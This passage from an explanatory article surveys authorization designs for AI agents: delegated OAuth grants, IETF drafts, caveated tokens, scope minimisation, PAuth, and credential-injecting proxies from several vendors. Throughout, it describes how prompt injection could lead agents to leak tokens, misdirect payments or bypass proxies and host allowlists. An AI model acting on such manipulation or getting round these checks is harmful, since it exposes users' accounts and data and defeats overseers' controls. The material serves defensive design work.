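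Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has a version in private beta. It uses an identity assertion grant, which *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines as a particular use of token exchange. Ana's assistant would get access to her Atlassian projects as follows.

1. Ana signs in through the company's identity provider, and the assistant receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
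2. The assistant sends the assertion to the identity provider and asks for access to Atlassian.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider issues a grant that names Ana in `sub`, the assistant in `client_id` and Atlassian's authorization server in `aud`.
4. The assistant presents the grant to Atlassian's authorization server, which applies its own policy and issues an access token.

The grant identifies both the user and the agent, and Atlassian keeps control of its own tokens. Administrators can also change access in one place. The Agentic AI Foundation describes access that changes as employees join, move between departments and leave. If Ana leaves, the identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but an access token Atlassian has already issued may work until it expires.

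The Agentic AI Foundation also argues that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. Without them, however, an assistant may be connected to a dozen services on an employee's first day, including some the employee never uses, and an attacker who manipulates the assistant could reach all of them. Administrators can reduce this risk by approving fewer servers for each role.

### Drafts on agent identity

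The identity assertion grant is still an Internet-Draft, not a finished standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Individuals can publish drafts without IETF endorsement, so adoption by a working group is a meaningful step.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards to agents and proposes no new protocol. Each agent has one unique identifier and short-lived credentials that the language model must never be able to access. When the agent works for a user, the resource server must consider both the `client_id` and the `sub` in the agent's access token. An agent working on its own behalf uses its own credentials to get a token. Every audit record must include the agent, any user it acted for, the resource,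 the requested action and the decision. Kasselman and colleagues also say that clicking "approve" in an agent's interface is not enough to authorize an action, because the authorization server has to issue a grant that reflects the approval.

Several smaller drafts address parts of the problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors across token types. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) finds a similar inconsistency in audit logs, which often record isolated events without the delegation behind them. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including one for multi-hop delegation. Kumar (2026) combines sender-constrained tokens with token exchanges that narrow an agent's permissions.

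| Draft | Status |
|---|---|
| Parecki and colleagues | OAuth working group document; version 04 of 21 May 2026 had an expiry date of 22 November 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE), which had replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, by 9 September 2026 |
| McGuinness | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
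| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft of 18 May 2026, with an expiry date of 19 November 2026 |
| Xue | Individual draft of 6 July 2026 |
| Kumar | Individual draft of August 2026, due to expire on 3 March 2027 |

The IETF's OAuth working group had presentations on the identity assertion grant and on gaps in agent authorization at its July 2026 meeting.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

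In token exchange, an agent that wants to pass on fewer permissions has to ask the authorization server for a new token. Macaroons, which date from 2014, let the agent narrow its token without asking the server. Any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but cannot remove those already there.

Macaroons do this with HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. Suppose the payroll server has a secret key *k* and creates a token with the identifier *id*. Its signature is

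*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*).

The assistant adds the caveat *c*₁, "payslips only", and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁).

It sends the tax agent *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. The tax agent can add *c*₂, "2026 only", by computing *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). It cannot remove *c*₁, because that would require *s*₀. The payroll server has *k*, so it can recompute the chain and reject the token if the final signature doesn't match or the request breaks a caveat.

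A service needs the secret key to check a macaroon. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check the token. Each added block of restrictions has its own signature, and removing a block would require a private key that later holders don't have.

In both designs, a holder can narrow a token but doesn't have to. The assistant also keeps the wider version after sending a narrower one to the tax agent. If the model chooses the caveats, an attacker who manipulates it can make it pass on the token without adding any. Ordinary software therefore has to add them, using rules that the model cannot change.

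Ibrahim and Li see another limit in tokens whose contents are fixed when they are issued, because an agent's circumstances can change during a task. They propose recording each delegation in a central graph and evaluating it at every request. An employee could then let an agent read their email only while the agent is operating inside the company network.

### A gap analysis of delegation between agents

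Dantuluri and Sundi tested how well existing software and standards limit agents that delegate to other agents. Their analysis, dated 31 August 2026, assumes that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and it sets eight requirements. Authority must be traceable to a person, and each delegation may only narrow it. Credentials must be short-lived, bound to their holder and backed by keys that rotate automatically. Revocation must take effect promptly, audit records must reveal any tampering, and software outside the model must make every access decision.

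In a test of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a script replaced the model, and the framework's tools carried out calls beyond the agent's task. The assessment of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, was based on inspecting the code that runs tools. None of the three met any of the requirements by default, and none claims to be an authorization system, so developers have to add these controls themselves. MCP partly met some of the requirements but had no way to narrow authority at each hop.

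They then compared nine standards and token designs against the same list. The table gives their ratings for seven of the nine and leaves out the requirements that each meets only in part.

| Standard or design | Meets fully | Does not meet |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Short lifetimes, decisions outside the model | Binding to the holder, key rotation |
| Token exchange | Traceability, short lifetimes | Binding to the holder, key rotation, revocation, decisions outside the model |
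| Mutual TLS and DPoP | Binding to the holder | All the others |
| SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software | Binding to the holder, short lifetimes, key rotation | Narrowing, audit, decisions outside the model |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Traceability, narrowing, decisions outside the model | Key rotation; for macaroons, also audit |

The paper's ratings, again based on reading the specifications, are not entirely consistent. In one table, MCP gets partial credit for key rotation and revocation but none for audit, while in another it gets the reverse.

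No single standard meets all eight requirements, and Dantuluri and Sundi find no published standard for using the existing ones together. They do not find that the existing standards conflict. The missing standard would require a new token at each hop that is narrower than the last, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent. It would also require software outside the model to enforce the token's limits. Kumar's draft from the same month covers some of this combination but leaves policy languages and audit storage to other specifications.

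Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in about 160 lines of Python to show that SPIFFE-style identities, token exchange and macaroon-style caveats can work together. It checks every tool call, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomized scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent lower in the chain could perform every action with an ordinary broad token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

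The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is largely a result of the set-up, since the broker allowed each agent exactly the actions in its assigned task and the environment was synthetic. No live model was used, so the tests do not measure how often a real task would need permissions nobody had anticipated. Binding tokens to agents failed, as the authors expected, when an attacker could present the victim agent's identity.

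They report that the broker also blocked the confused deputy attack, but it blocks only actions outside the agent's task. If the tax agent's task includes emailing Ana's payslip to an accountant and its permissions don't fix the address, the broker would also let a manipulated agent send the payslip elsewhere.

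## Can a token be limited to one task?

Suppose Ana asks an agent to correct one sentence in one file on GitHub, a service that hosts code, and gives it a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository Ana can access. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories but not to one file or one change.

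Applications make a token broader than necessary when they request scopes that their tools never use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested for several connected services with the smallest set that would support the same tools, and found excess scopes in six connections. ChatGPT's Gmail tools could only read email, but the scopes also allowed changing and deleting it. They covered 50 of Gmail's methods (the operations a program can call), when 32 would have been enough.

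### Why scopes follow types of operation

A service defines its scopes before it knows what any user will ask for, and the same list must work for every application. Types of operation make suitable scopes because they are few and a consent page can explain them. Zhu and colleagues counted 10 scopes for Gmail's 79 methods. Slack has 84 scopes for 247 methods, but its standard permission to send a message typically covers everyone in the workspace.

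Finer scopes help only up to a point. A bank could define a scope for transfers of up to $500, but it would need separate scopes for each recipient, date and amount. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the combinations multiply and that some values don't exist yet when the user consents. If Ana asks an agent to pay a quarter of her card balance, no scope written in advance can specify the amount.

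*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for giving staff permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could compute the permissions each time. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an open-source authorization system, describes a simple version in which the agent starts with no permissions and receives one to create a ticket only in project X. This works only if the system that holds the tickets can check a permission that narrow. According to the guide, most agent credentials grant broad access because systems cannot do this.

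### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope works with the scopes that services already have. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if the set includes scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(*s*) be the number of methods that *s* permits. MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. It then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't have yet. In tests with invented requests for ten real applications, this added 1–6% to the running time. Commercial language models given the same job found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The cost to users was more interruptions: in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, they had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending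 on their habits.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One scope permits 286 methods, including some that change data, while another is read-only but permits 565 methods across more services. MiniScope's cost formula would select the scope with write access, but a company worried about deletion would prefer the read-only one. Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 30% and 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, had no single smallest grant, compared with 3% of the tasks built from Google's resources. Xu did not observe real agents at work, so they may encounter such cases more or less often.

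Even with the smallest set of scopes, an agent can use them for something other than its task. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not stop an attacker who gets the agent to make a different call within the same scope, or the same call with different arguments.

### Asking for more access during the work

An agent can also start with few permissions and request others when it needs them, which is known as incremental consent. MCP calls its procedure for this step-up authorization:

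1. The server refuses the client's first request and can name the scope it needs, such as `files:read`. The client requests only that scope. If the server names none, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata, which should contain only the minimum for basic use.
2. The agent later tries to edit a file. The server refuses with a 403 status code, the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the missing scope, `files:write`.
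3. The client asks the authorization server for a new token that combines the scopes it had requested before with the missing one, and the user decides whether to allow it.
4. The client retries the edit, and gives up after a few failures.

Under the Model Context Protocol, the client combines old and new scopes so that the agent keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. The token's permissions therefore accumulate as the work goes on, and no step in the procedure removes `files:write` after the edit. That scope also covers every file Ana can change, not just the one that prompted the request.

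Step-up authorization helps when an attacker's instruction needs a permission that the agent lacks. Zhu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent so far has only read access, so MiniScope prompts the user for permission to send and delete messages, and the user can refuse. But the reply also needs a new permission, so the user has to notice that deletion doesn't belong in the request.

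### Naming the account, action and amount

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9396, let a client describe the permission it wants in structured data. To pay one bill, an agent could send the bank's authorization server this description:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
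  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "120.00" }
}
```

The consent page can show Ana the payee and the amount, and the bank can refuse a payment of €121 or one to another account. The bank first has to define this type of request and write software that enforces its fields.

Sharma and colleagues object that every call would need its own permission, so the user would again have to confirm each step. They overstate this a little, because one request can list several payments. Their other objection, that the client must know every value when the user consents, is harder to answer. The agent could look up Ana's card balance first, then request permission for the exact payment, but Ana would have to check the arithmetic herself.

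### PAuth: deriving permissions from the request

Sharma and colleagues propose a design called PAuth, which treats the user's request as the permission. Each service works out which calls the request implies, carries those out without asking, and checks with the user about any others. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000.

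1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent cannot alter it. Both banks receive the text and a description of all the available tools.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program may contain tool calls, conditions, arithmetic and a few operations on lists, but no loops. The model has no access to emails, web pages or other outside data, so an attacker can't use those to inject instructions.
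3. Ordinary software checks that the program follows the restricted grammar. If it doesn't, the model gets two more attempts, after which the bank authorizes nothing in advance.
4. More ordinary software goes through the program and keeps only the steps and conditions that affect a call to the bank's own tools. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. Chase's slice, slightly simplified, is:

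```
balance = Citi.getBalance(user's Citi account)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from user's Chase account, to Citi, balance / 4)
```

5. The software turns the slice into rules for checking calls. Nobody ever runs the program itself.
6. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and the call that produced it.
7. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and makes the payment because the result matches.

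Only step 2 uses a language model. If an attacker gets the agent to request $301, or to send the $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user about that specific payment. An ordinary token with a transfer scope would have allowed both payments.

#### How well it worked

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 from AgentDojo and five shopping tasks they wrote themselves. AgentDojo uses simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks to test agents against prompt injection. They also made 634 calls that the tasks did not justify, with changed amounts or recipients, unnecessary tools or skipped conditions. GPT-4.1 did the main translations, and three other models produced correct programs for the subsets they received. The results were the same in AgentDojo's own environment and on OpenClaw, an agent system that users run on their own machines.

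| Wording of the tasks | Tasks that ran without a question to the user | Unjustified calls that PAuth caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Reworded to include all details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

PAuth "catches" a call by asking the user about it, so the user can still approve the call by mistake. One original task was to check and update next month's rent payment. The reworded task adds the name of the scheduled transaction and the new amount.

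The 71% is probably a better guide to everyday use than the 100%, since the researchers reworded the other tasks to suit PAuth. The perfect score on unjustified calls is less surprising than it looks, because an exact comparison will reject any changed amount or recipient once the rules are correct. The experiment therefore mostly tested the translation. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, and each service involved has to pay for its own translation.

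#### The case against PAuth

Many tasks change as the agent learns more. PAuth can handle an unknown value if the request fixes how to compute it, as with the card balance. But when a value comes from an unread file or a language model's judgement, the service has to ask the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent read the file first and put the value, highlighted, into a new request for the user to sign. This makes prompt injection possible again. If an attacker has changed an account number in the file, the agent may copy it into the request, and the bank will enforce the attacker's version exactly. PAuth's security therefore depends on the user checking each request carefully. Surapani and colleagues also warn that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for a broader slice than the user intended.

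Translation errors are another risk. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistake will nearly always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This argument is convincing for account numbers but less convincing for conditions. If the model leaves out "only if the balance is over $1,000", the rule becomes wider, and a payment that should not happen goes through unchecked. None of the four models made such an error in these tests, but the requests were short and mostly unambiguous.

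Services also have little reason to be the first to adopt PAuth. Each would need a language model, signing keys and new software around its tools, and services that haven't adopted PAuth don't enforce its limits. Every participating service sees the full text of the request, so a bank might learn why someone is making a payment. A company could run the checks for outside services at a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, but the company's security would then depend on that proxy.

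### What narrower permissions cost in usefulness

A system that refuses everything is perfectly secure but useless, so Surapani and colleagues want researchers to report wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers as PAuth, did part of this for five other systems. For 97 AgentDojo tasks, it presented each system with calls that the task needed and calls that it didn't. It weighted the unnecessary calls by potential harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. Separately, it measured how many tasks an agent completed with and without each system.

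| System | How it decides | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call against the request | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes rules for the task and updates them | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
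| AC4A | A model writes rules once per task | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model blocks destructive or irreversible calls | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

A list of the tool names each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, allowed 35.5% of unnecessary calls, more than any of the five systems did. Progent and AC4A allowed almost the same share, but the shares of tasks they completed differed by 37 percentage points. In one task, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent and AC4A also allowed it to set the rent to zero, CaMeL refused the correct amount, and Permission Assistant allowed only 1,200.

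These figures come from tests in which Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the rules. The first four systems are too close to rank by how much access they remove, because their scores change when the same test is rerun. AgentDojo's validation confirmed only 27% of the labels for necessary and unnecessary calls, and the researchers labeled the rest using their own rules. The researchers also could not show that tighter permissions stopped attacks, because AgentDojo's standard attack already failed against their unprotected agent. PAuth was not in the comparison, and its perfect scores came from different calls and partly reworded tasks.

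Other results are more favourable but narrower. *SkillScope* (2026) restricts skills, the add-on instructions and code that users install in agents. It cut the number of skills that took unnecessary actions from 95 to 13, and the agents still completed all 249 test tasks. Deleting the excess actions outright made the skills much less useful, because an action that is unnecessary for one task may be needed for another.

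*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad permissions with task-specific ones in a few AgentDojo scenarios. Task-specific permissions reduced the attack success rate by 33 or 58 percentage points, depending on how the researchers sampled the runs. Their effect on usefulness was unclear, with estimates ranging from a large loss to a large gain, and the study tested only one small model, which failed some tasks entirely. The paper also notes that fixed permissions don't specify how often an action may happen. A $100 payment to a friend could pass the same check twice unless the bank tracks how many times it has been made.

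### Accounts and servers the agent acquires

All these methods decide whether an agent may make a call, but some calls give the agent a new resource, such as an account, a server or a key, with permissions that nobody chose for the task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The payment, price and delivery are all in order, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A check on the purchase would miss this, because the same purchase could have produced a harmless server.

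Cloud providers already deal with some cases. Amazon, for instance, separates permission to start a server from permission to attach a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang propose a general procedure in which a broker, software between the agent and the provider, receives whatever the agent acquires:

1. The broker checks the proposed purchase or registration, reserves any money it needs and sends the order.
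2. It puts the new resource in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
3. It reads the resource's actual permissions from the provider's records, not from what the agent requested.
4. It compares them with the limits for the task, taking into account everything else the agent has acquired. If the permissions fit, the agent gets a reference to the resource but never the real credential.
5. It checks again each time the agent uses the resource.

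It matters to look at all of an agent's resources together, because resources that are harmless alone can be risky in combination. A company might let an agent hold a key for reading sensitive data or a key for publishing, but not both. Money spent is a poor measure of access, because an agent could register four free workers under different names when its limit is one, or get a refund for a key that still works.

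In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected the design to Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Because the researchers defined these cases in advance, the results show that the software follows its rules but don't show whether the rules cover what real providers deliver. The design also needs reliable records from the provider and complete control over the agent's routes to the resource. The broker can't quarantine a working key that a provider gives directly to the agent.

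## What does a proxy between agent and services control?

A token can leak if the agent holds it, even if it has the narrowest scope the service offers. The broker that Zhu and Wang propose avoids this by keeping the real credential and giving the agent a reference to a new resource. A proxy can also keep a company's existing credentials from the agent. The agent sends its requests with a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential before forwarding them, which is called credential injection. The proxy can also refuse some requests, since they pass through it.

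### One request, from placeholder to log

Suppose Ana asks an agent to list last week's bug reports from her team's GitHub repository. The agent writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access. Details vary by product, but the request typically goes as follows.

1. When the developer's application starts the session, it attaches a vault that contains Ana's GitHub token. In the sandbox, the program finds only a placeholder, a string that no service accepts.
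2. The program sends GitHub a request with the placeholder in the header where the token belongs.
3. The request reaches the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The proxy identifies the session and therefore whose credentials to use.
4. The proxy checks the destination against an allowlist, and may check the operation too. If a rule forbids the request, the proxy refuses it and logs the refusal.
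5. The proxy fetches Ana's token and checks whether GitHub may receive it. OpenAI, which runs such a proxy for agents on its platform, keeps separate lists of the hosts a sandbox may contact and the hosts that may receive each credential. A sandbox can then download software from a registry that never receives the GitHub token.
6. The proxy puts the real token in place of the placeholder and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
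7. GitHub's answer returns through the proxy to the program, and the proxy logs the request.

If the program prints its token, the output shows only the placeholder, which is useless on another machine. Misuse is still possible, because the proxy adds the real token to any request that passes its checks.

### Why Anthropic moved credentials out of the container

Managed Agents is a service that runs long agent tasks for developers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, divides an agent into a session (the log of everything that has happened), a harness (the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls) and a sandbox. The first version of the service put all three in one container, which made file edits simple and meant Anthropic did not have to design interfaces between the parts.

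It also meant code written by the model ran next to the credentials. An attacker "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to get them, and could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. A container failure also lost the whole session, and engineers could not properly debug a stuck container because it often held user data.

In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool. Many sessions never need a container, so the median wait for the first output fell by about 60%. Credentials for MCP tools stay in a vault, and even the harness never receives them. A tool call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to find the right credentials and call the outside service. A later release, described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, extended the vaults to environment variables,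 so command-line tools in the sandbox can use the placeholder method from Ana's example.

For Git, Anthropic instead uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start. It also connects the token to the local Git setup, so the agent can send and fetch changes without handling the token. Anthropic does not explain how this setup keeps the token from other code in the same sandbox.

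#### The argument about narrow scopes

Anthropic decided against leaving narrowly scoped tokens in the container. Such a design is safe only if Claude can't do much with the few permissions a token has, and that becomes less certain as the models improve. For example, a token that can only propose code changes seems harmless, but it may give indirect access to other secrets if every proposal starts an automated build that can read them. A more capable model is more likely to find such a connection.

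This is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox, but it applies to proxies too, because every proxy rule assumes that there are things a model can't do with the requests the rule permits. Moving the token out of the sandbox also doesn't change its permissions. It does prevent the token from being used elsewhere, such as on an attacker's machine, after the session has ended and without an entry in the proxy's log.

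### Docker's proxy on the user's own computer

Docker Sandboxes run a coding agent in a small virtual machine on the user's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the same computer but outside the virtual machine. The real credentials are normally in the operating system's keychain, and the agent sees only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent calls a service over HTTPS, the proxy overwrites the authentication header with the real credential. It forwards unencrypted HTTP requests without adding a credential, because anyone on the route could read the credential.

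| | Anthropic's vaults | Docker Sandboxes | OpenAI's vaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the real credential | Anthropic | The user's computer | OpenAI |
| Where the proxy can insert it | Headers, body or both | Headers | Headers |
| Hosts that may receive it | A list, or any host | Domains set for each service, or a list | A list of exact host names |
| Whether a running session gets a replaced credential | Yes | Yes | No, it needs a new session |

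The table covers credentials that programs in a sandbox use, not those for MCP servers. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends inserting credentials only in request headers, because an agent often builds the request body from material it is working on. If the placeholder ended up in the text of a public comment, the proxy could replace it with the real key and publish it. The default is to insert the key in both headers and body, so a developer has to choose this restriction.

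The last row matters after a key is stolen, because a developer who replaces the key in OpenAI's vault also has to restart the sessions that use it. Deleting the vault's copy doesn't revoke the key with the service that issued it.

Credentials can also come back in a response. If a program uses a stored secret to obtain a temporary token, Anthropic's proxy passes the new token into the sandbox unmasked, so Anthropic advises developers to make that exchange themselves and store the result. When Docker manages a sign-in, it replaces the tokens with dummy values unless an add-on opts out. Docker's proxy also searches responses for secrets that users define, in case a service repeats the request headers in an error message. It recognises a secret in its original text or three common encodings, but misses one that the service splits across fields or sends in a WebSocket message.

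Neither company's proxy can protect a credential that the user has left in the project's files. Docker offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of a repository and cannot change the original, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can still read the original, including any files containing passwords and keys that Git doesn't track.

### What each check needs to see

Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts the request. A proxy that doesn't decrypt it can see the host name the program gives when it opens the connection, but not the path, the headers or the body.

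| Check | What the proxy must see | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The host name given when the connection opens | Allow GitHub and refuse other sites |
| Method and path | The decrypted request | Allow reading bug reports but not deleting a repository |
| Arguments | The decrypted body, or headers that repeat the arguments | Allow mail to colleagues only |
| Credential | The decrypted headers | Refuse a key that doesn't belong to this session |
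| Rate | The session's identity and a count of its requests | Allow 20 messages an hour |
| Returned content | The decrypted response | Withhold a page that contains instructions to the model |

Without decryption, a rate limit can only count connections, and one connection may carry many requests.

The host check is the easiest to set up but the least exact. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, says its sandbox firewall checks only the host name given at the start of a connection against the allowlist, so the encrypted request inside may name a different host on the same infrastructure. Many providers reject such a mismatch, but the firewall does not prevent it by default. Vercel recommends allowing narrow host names whose infrastructure serves nothing else. Even a correct match can permit too much. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing `github.com` allows all content on the site, including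 other users' content. Anthropic has had data leave through an allowed destination.

To check more than the host, a proxy usually has to decrypt the request and then send it to the service over a second encrypted connection. Programs in the sandbox accept this only if an administrator has configured them to trust certificates that the proxy issues. The administrator then has to manage certificates, and the proxy handles every password and document in plain text.

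A proxy doesn't have to intercept anything if the agent's software sends requests to it directly. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can have it send model requests to a proxy instead of to Anthropic. Similarly, an agent connects to an MCP gateway as if it were the MCP server. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira. The agent sends it a gateway key and the name of a profile that lists permitted tools. The gateway hides all other tools from the agent. It also checks every call, so it refuses a call to a hidden tool even if an attacker has told the agent about that tool. Docker has a separate MCP gateway that can check requests before a tool runs. Local MCP servers behind this gateway run on the user's computer, outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's network rules don't restrict them.

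A proxy can also check a request's path before adding a credential. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a rule that adds a GitHub token only to requests for repositories and for the user's own profile. LangSmith, an agent platform from the company LangChain, can also fetch per-user tokens as they are needed. Its proxy sends the host's name to the developer's own service, which returns the right header, and the proxy keeps that header for a set time. If the service fails, the proxy refuses the agent's request. By contrast, when an MCP credential is missing from Anthropic's vaults, the connection goes ahead without one and fails only if the server requires a token.

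Checking returned content is harder than checking requests. Anthropic can pass tool results through a classifier before its model reads them, and finds that a small, fast model is enough. Unlike an exact rule about hosts or recipients, this check adds a delay and will miss some attacks. But it is useful because it runs before the model can be manipulated, whereas all the checks on requests run afterward.

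#### What the log should contain

Anthropic advises companies to log all traffic at the proxy. Docker's policy log lists the hosts each sandbox contacted or tried to contact, with the rule that applied. Such a log can show that an agent kept trying to reach an unfamiliar site, but not what it sent to a permitted one.

Logging whole requests would answer that question, but it would also create a second copy of the company's prompts, code and documents. Tuskira's demonstration setup stores up to 1 MiB of each model request and up to 1 MiB of each response until an administrator turns this off.

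### Proxy settings that programs ignore

Many programs read a proxy's address from an environment variable such as `HTTP_PROXY`. *Agent Proxy*, from the secrets-management company Infisical, relies on this. A wrapper starts the agent with the variable set, and the proxy handles the traffic of every program that reads the variable. Most common tools do, including Git and Python's package installer, but the built-in function for web requests in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, ignores it by default. An agent that writes its own programs may therefore bypass the proxy by accident, and an attacker can make it do so.

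The proxy's allowlist works only if the agent can't bypass the proxy. If the network has another route to the internet, the agent can send whatever it has read to any address. Bypassing the proxy doesn't expose the credentials, because the agent never had them.

Network rules can close that route. Anthropic describes several ways to do it:

- A container has no network access at all, only a local socket that leads to the proxy.
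- A virtual machine has no external network interface and reaches the proxy through a channel on the host.
- A cloud server has no route to the internet, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections except those to the proxy.

A program that ignores the proxy setting then fails to connect. To let such programs connect, the company can add a transparent proxy, which intercepts traffic in the network regardless of the program's proxy setting.

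Docker combines a proxy setting with control of the sandbox's network. All outgoing TCP connections, the kind that web traffic normally uses, pass through the proxy on the user's computer, so the same network policy applies even to programs that ignore the setting. Those programs don't get credentials, however, so they send the dummy value and the service rejects their requests. Docker also blocks other kinds of traffic by default and applies its policy to name lookups. LangSmith controls the sandbox's network in a similar way. Loganathan's reason is that agents often run code that nobody at the company wrote, so nobody can guarantee that all of it will use a proxy setting.

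### Requests that need a signature

Swapping a placeholder for the real secret in a header works only if the request would normally contain the secret. Requests signed with SigV4, AWS's usual authentication method, don't contain it. The program computes a signature from the secret key and the request, and AWS checks the signature with its own copy of the key. A program that has only a placeholder computes the wrong signature, and the proxy can't correct it by replacing text because the placeholder isn't in the request.

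DPoP also fails if the client has only a placeholder token, because the hash in its proof then doesn't match the real token. A company that wants to use both placeholders and DPoP needs a proxy that holds the private key and creates the proofs itself.

The general solution is to sign outside the sandbox. OpenAI tells developers to keep the key in their own application and give the agent a function that performs the operation. Docker is less restrictive with SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines. The private keys stay on the user's computer, where programs in the sandbox can't copy them, but any of those programs can request any signature. This is on by default for most agents. A manipulated agent could therefore log in to any server that accepts the user's key and that the network policy permits. A function that only lists the files in one folder would be much safer, because the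 developer has already decided what the key can sign.

### The proxy as a target

A proxy that adds credentials needs access to all of them. Infisical's proxy, for example, must be able to read every secret it applies, and one proxy can serve many agents. An attacker who breaks into it therefore gets more than they would by breaking into any single sandbox. A proxy may also be able to reach internal systems that an agent can't, so it needs rules limiting where it can connect. Tuskira's gateway refuses private network addresses by default and always blocks the address from which cloud servers fetch their credentials.

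Custom proxies are a particular worry. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, while an allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. Its deployment guide lists existing proxies that companies can use, but popular software also has faults and attracts attackers. One of the listed proxies is LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, which is a proxy between applications and model providers.

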